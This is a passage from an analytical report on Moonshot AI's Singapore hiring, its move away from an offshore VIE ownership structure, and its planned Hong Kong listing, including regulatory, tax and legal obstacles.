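The NDRC prohibited a transfer of control to a foreign company, and nothing known about the Singapore job would give one control of Moonshot. The job also doesn't move researchers out of China. Moonshot registered its Singapore company in 2023 and kept its headquarters in Beijing, so one sales vacancy is weak evidence that it is trying to escape Chinese regulation.

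Two of the concerns Zhou lists could still arise in a small way. If a bank in Singapore wanted Kimi adapted to its own documents, Moonshot's engineers might have to share unpublished training methods with colleagues or customers abroad. A salesperson using Chinese customer records would have to follow the data rules. Moonshot can manage both concerns by keeping the technical work and the records in Beijing, though this would slow its local service.

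The risk would be much greater if Moonshot moved a research team to Singapore, transferred its rights in Kimi to Novascent or sold a large stake to an American company. The Chinese authorities would probably resist any of these steps at least as strongly as they did with Manus, because Moonshot develops its own models. The Chinese state also has a direct interest in the company. In May, Yicai Global (2026) relayed a report that several state-owned companies had become Moonshot shareholders and that the new investors included the Beijing AI Industry Fund.

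### Bringing the ownership back to China

Moonshot has been moving its ownership in the opposite direction from Manus. Its parent company is in the Cayman Islands, as are those of Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese technology companies have long used this arrangement, called a red-chip structure, because it lets foreign funds buy shares in dollars under laws they know.

The Cayman company controlled the Beijing business through contracts instead of shares, according to The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*. This arrangement is called a variable interest entity (VIE). China restricts foreign ownership of some internet businesses, so Chinese citizens, often the founders, hold the operating company's shares and sign contracts that pass its profits and control to the foreign parent. Yang's 51.8% of the Beijing company may therefore be a poor measure of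 his stake in the whole group.

In the spring of 2026, China's securities regulator signalled that companies registered abroad would find it harder to get approval to list. The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures* attributes the warning partly to the Manus deal, and reports that the AI developer StepFun and the driverless-car company DeepRoute.ai were also considering changing their offshore structures. *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* (Li, 2026) describes the same pressure on a wider group of companies. Moonshot first asked for a waiver, according to The Next Web. In May it told shareholders by email that it would start dismantling its offshore structure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

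The work was still under way in November. 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026) summarizes a 13 November Wall Street Journal report on the plan. Under the plan, Moonshot would buy back early investors' shares in the Cayman company, and the investors would put the money into the main operating company in China.

Suppose a foreign fund paid $20 million in 2024 for shares now worth $300 million. If Moonshot bought them back for $300 million, the fund might owe tax on a gain of $280 million, even though it had to reinvest all the cash. If Moonshot paid only $20 million, the fund would have no gain to declare, but it would need a firm promise that the same $20 million would buy an equivalent stake in Beijing. Tax officials might also question such a low price. The reports don't include the price Moonshot will pay.

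Foreign investors also need to know how they will get their money out. They may keep the option of trading in dollars through an entity outside mainland China, according to 钛媒体's summary. It is unclear whether Chinese regulators will limit their stakes. If regulators decided that part of Kimi's business was in a field closed to foreign investment, a 2021 rule would cap combined foreign holdings at 30% of the listed company and any single foreign holding at 10%. Zhou adds that share purchases through a stock exchange can also lead to a security review if they affect national security.

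The change could affect Novascent too. If Moonshot closes the Cayman company, it may well put Novascent under the Beijing company. Moonshot would then need to register new money from Beijing as an outbound investment. Novascent would also be more exposed to American restrictions, because if the US brought back the suspended affiliates rule and put the Beijing company on the Entity List, the rule would cover Novascent. No public report says which company will own Novascent.

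### The Hong Kong listing

At the end of 2025, Moonshot had no plans to list soon. Yang wrote that it had more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in cash, according to Caixin Global's *Moonshot AI rules out quick IPO after raising $500 million* (2026). By March it was considering going public in Hong Kong, and in July it asked shareholders to approve a listing.

In early September the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Moonshot had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, which lets the exchange examine the draft prospectus before the public can read it. China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) names Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and the Chinese investment bank CICC as advisers. It puts the planned raise at $3 billion, while Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, gives $5 billion,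 which 钛媒体 treats as an upper limit. At October's valuation of about $50 billion, Moonshot would be selling very roughly 6% to 10% of the company.

Moonshot is expected to list in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026), which leaves little time to prepare. In September, The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* described the restructuring as already done, but Sacra cites the same Wall Street Journal report as evidence that it was unfinished two months later. Moonshot also needs clearance from Beijing, because Chinese regulators treat Hong Kong as an overseas market (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*). By early December there was no sign of a public prospectus or of that clearance.

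Moonshot could also list in Shanghai later, since a company can have shares in both markets. Registration in mainland China would make this simpler. Gordon notes that companies the state regards as national champions tend to choose a mainland exchange first. DeepSeek is aiming for Shanghai. Hong Kong gives Moonshot easier access to foreign investors, which suits a company that earns so much abroad.

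The dispute over Recurrent AI, the founders' earlier company, is another obstacle. In March, Recurrent's lawyers wrote to Moonshot's investors, accusing Yang and Zhang Yutao of making false statements to Recurrent's investors and enriching themselves at its expense. Reuters revealed the letter in October but could not determine whether the claims were accurate (*Exclusive-Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder*, 2026). Yang has denied the allegations, and a lawyer for the two founders said in 2024 that the case had no legal or factual basis. A settlement would remove a claim that buyers of the shares would otherwise have to assess.

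They would also have to consider accusations about how Moonshot trained its models. According to Sacra, Anthropic accused the company of unauthorized distillation again in September, and The Information reported in October that outputs from OpenAI's Astra had helped develop K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had not publicly responded to either.

### Do foreign sales staff help the listing?

A sales team in Singapore could make Moonshot more attractive to investors by suggesting that its foreign revenue will keep growing. This is an inference from the timing, and no source close to the company has publicly given it as the reason for the job. The closest evidence is in *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*, whose unnamed sources said Moonshot judged the time right to list after its annualized revenue reached $300 million in June. They did not mention foreign sales staff.

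钛媒体 expects investors to ask how much Moonshot depends on a few customers, what its computing costs and whether it generates cash. Yearly contracts with banks or insurers would reassure them more on these points than pay-as-you-go API sales.

But one salesperson is unlikely to win such contracts before a listing in early 2027, because large buyers often take months to review a supplier. The accounts in a Hong Kong prospectus can also be up to six months old. For a March listing, they could end in September 2026, before Moonshot advertised the job. The new employee's sales would then not appear in those accounts, though the hire could help Moonshot describe its plans.
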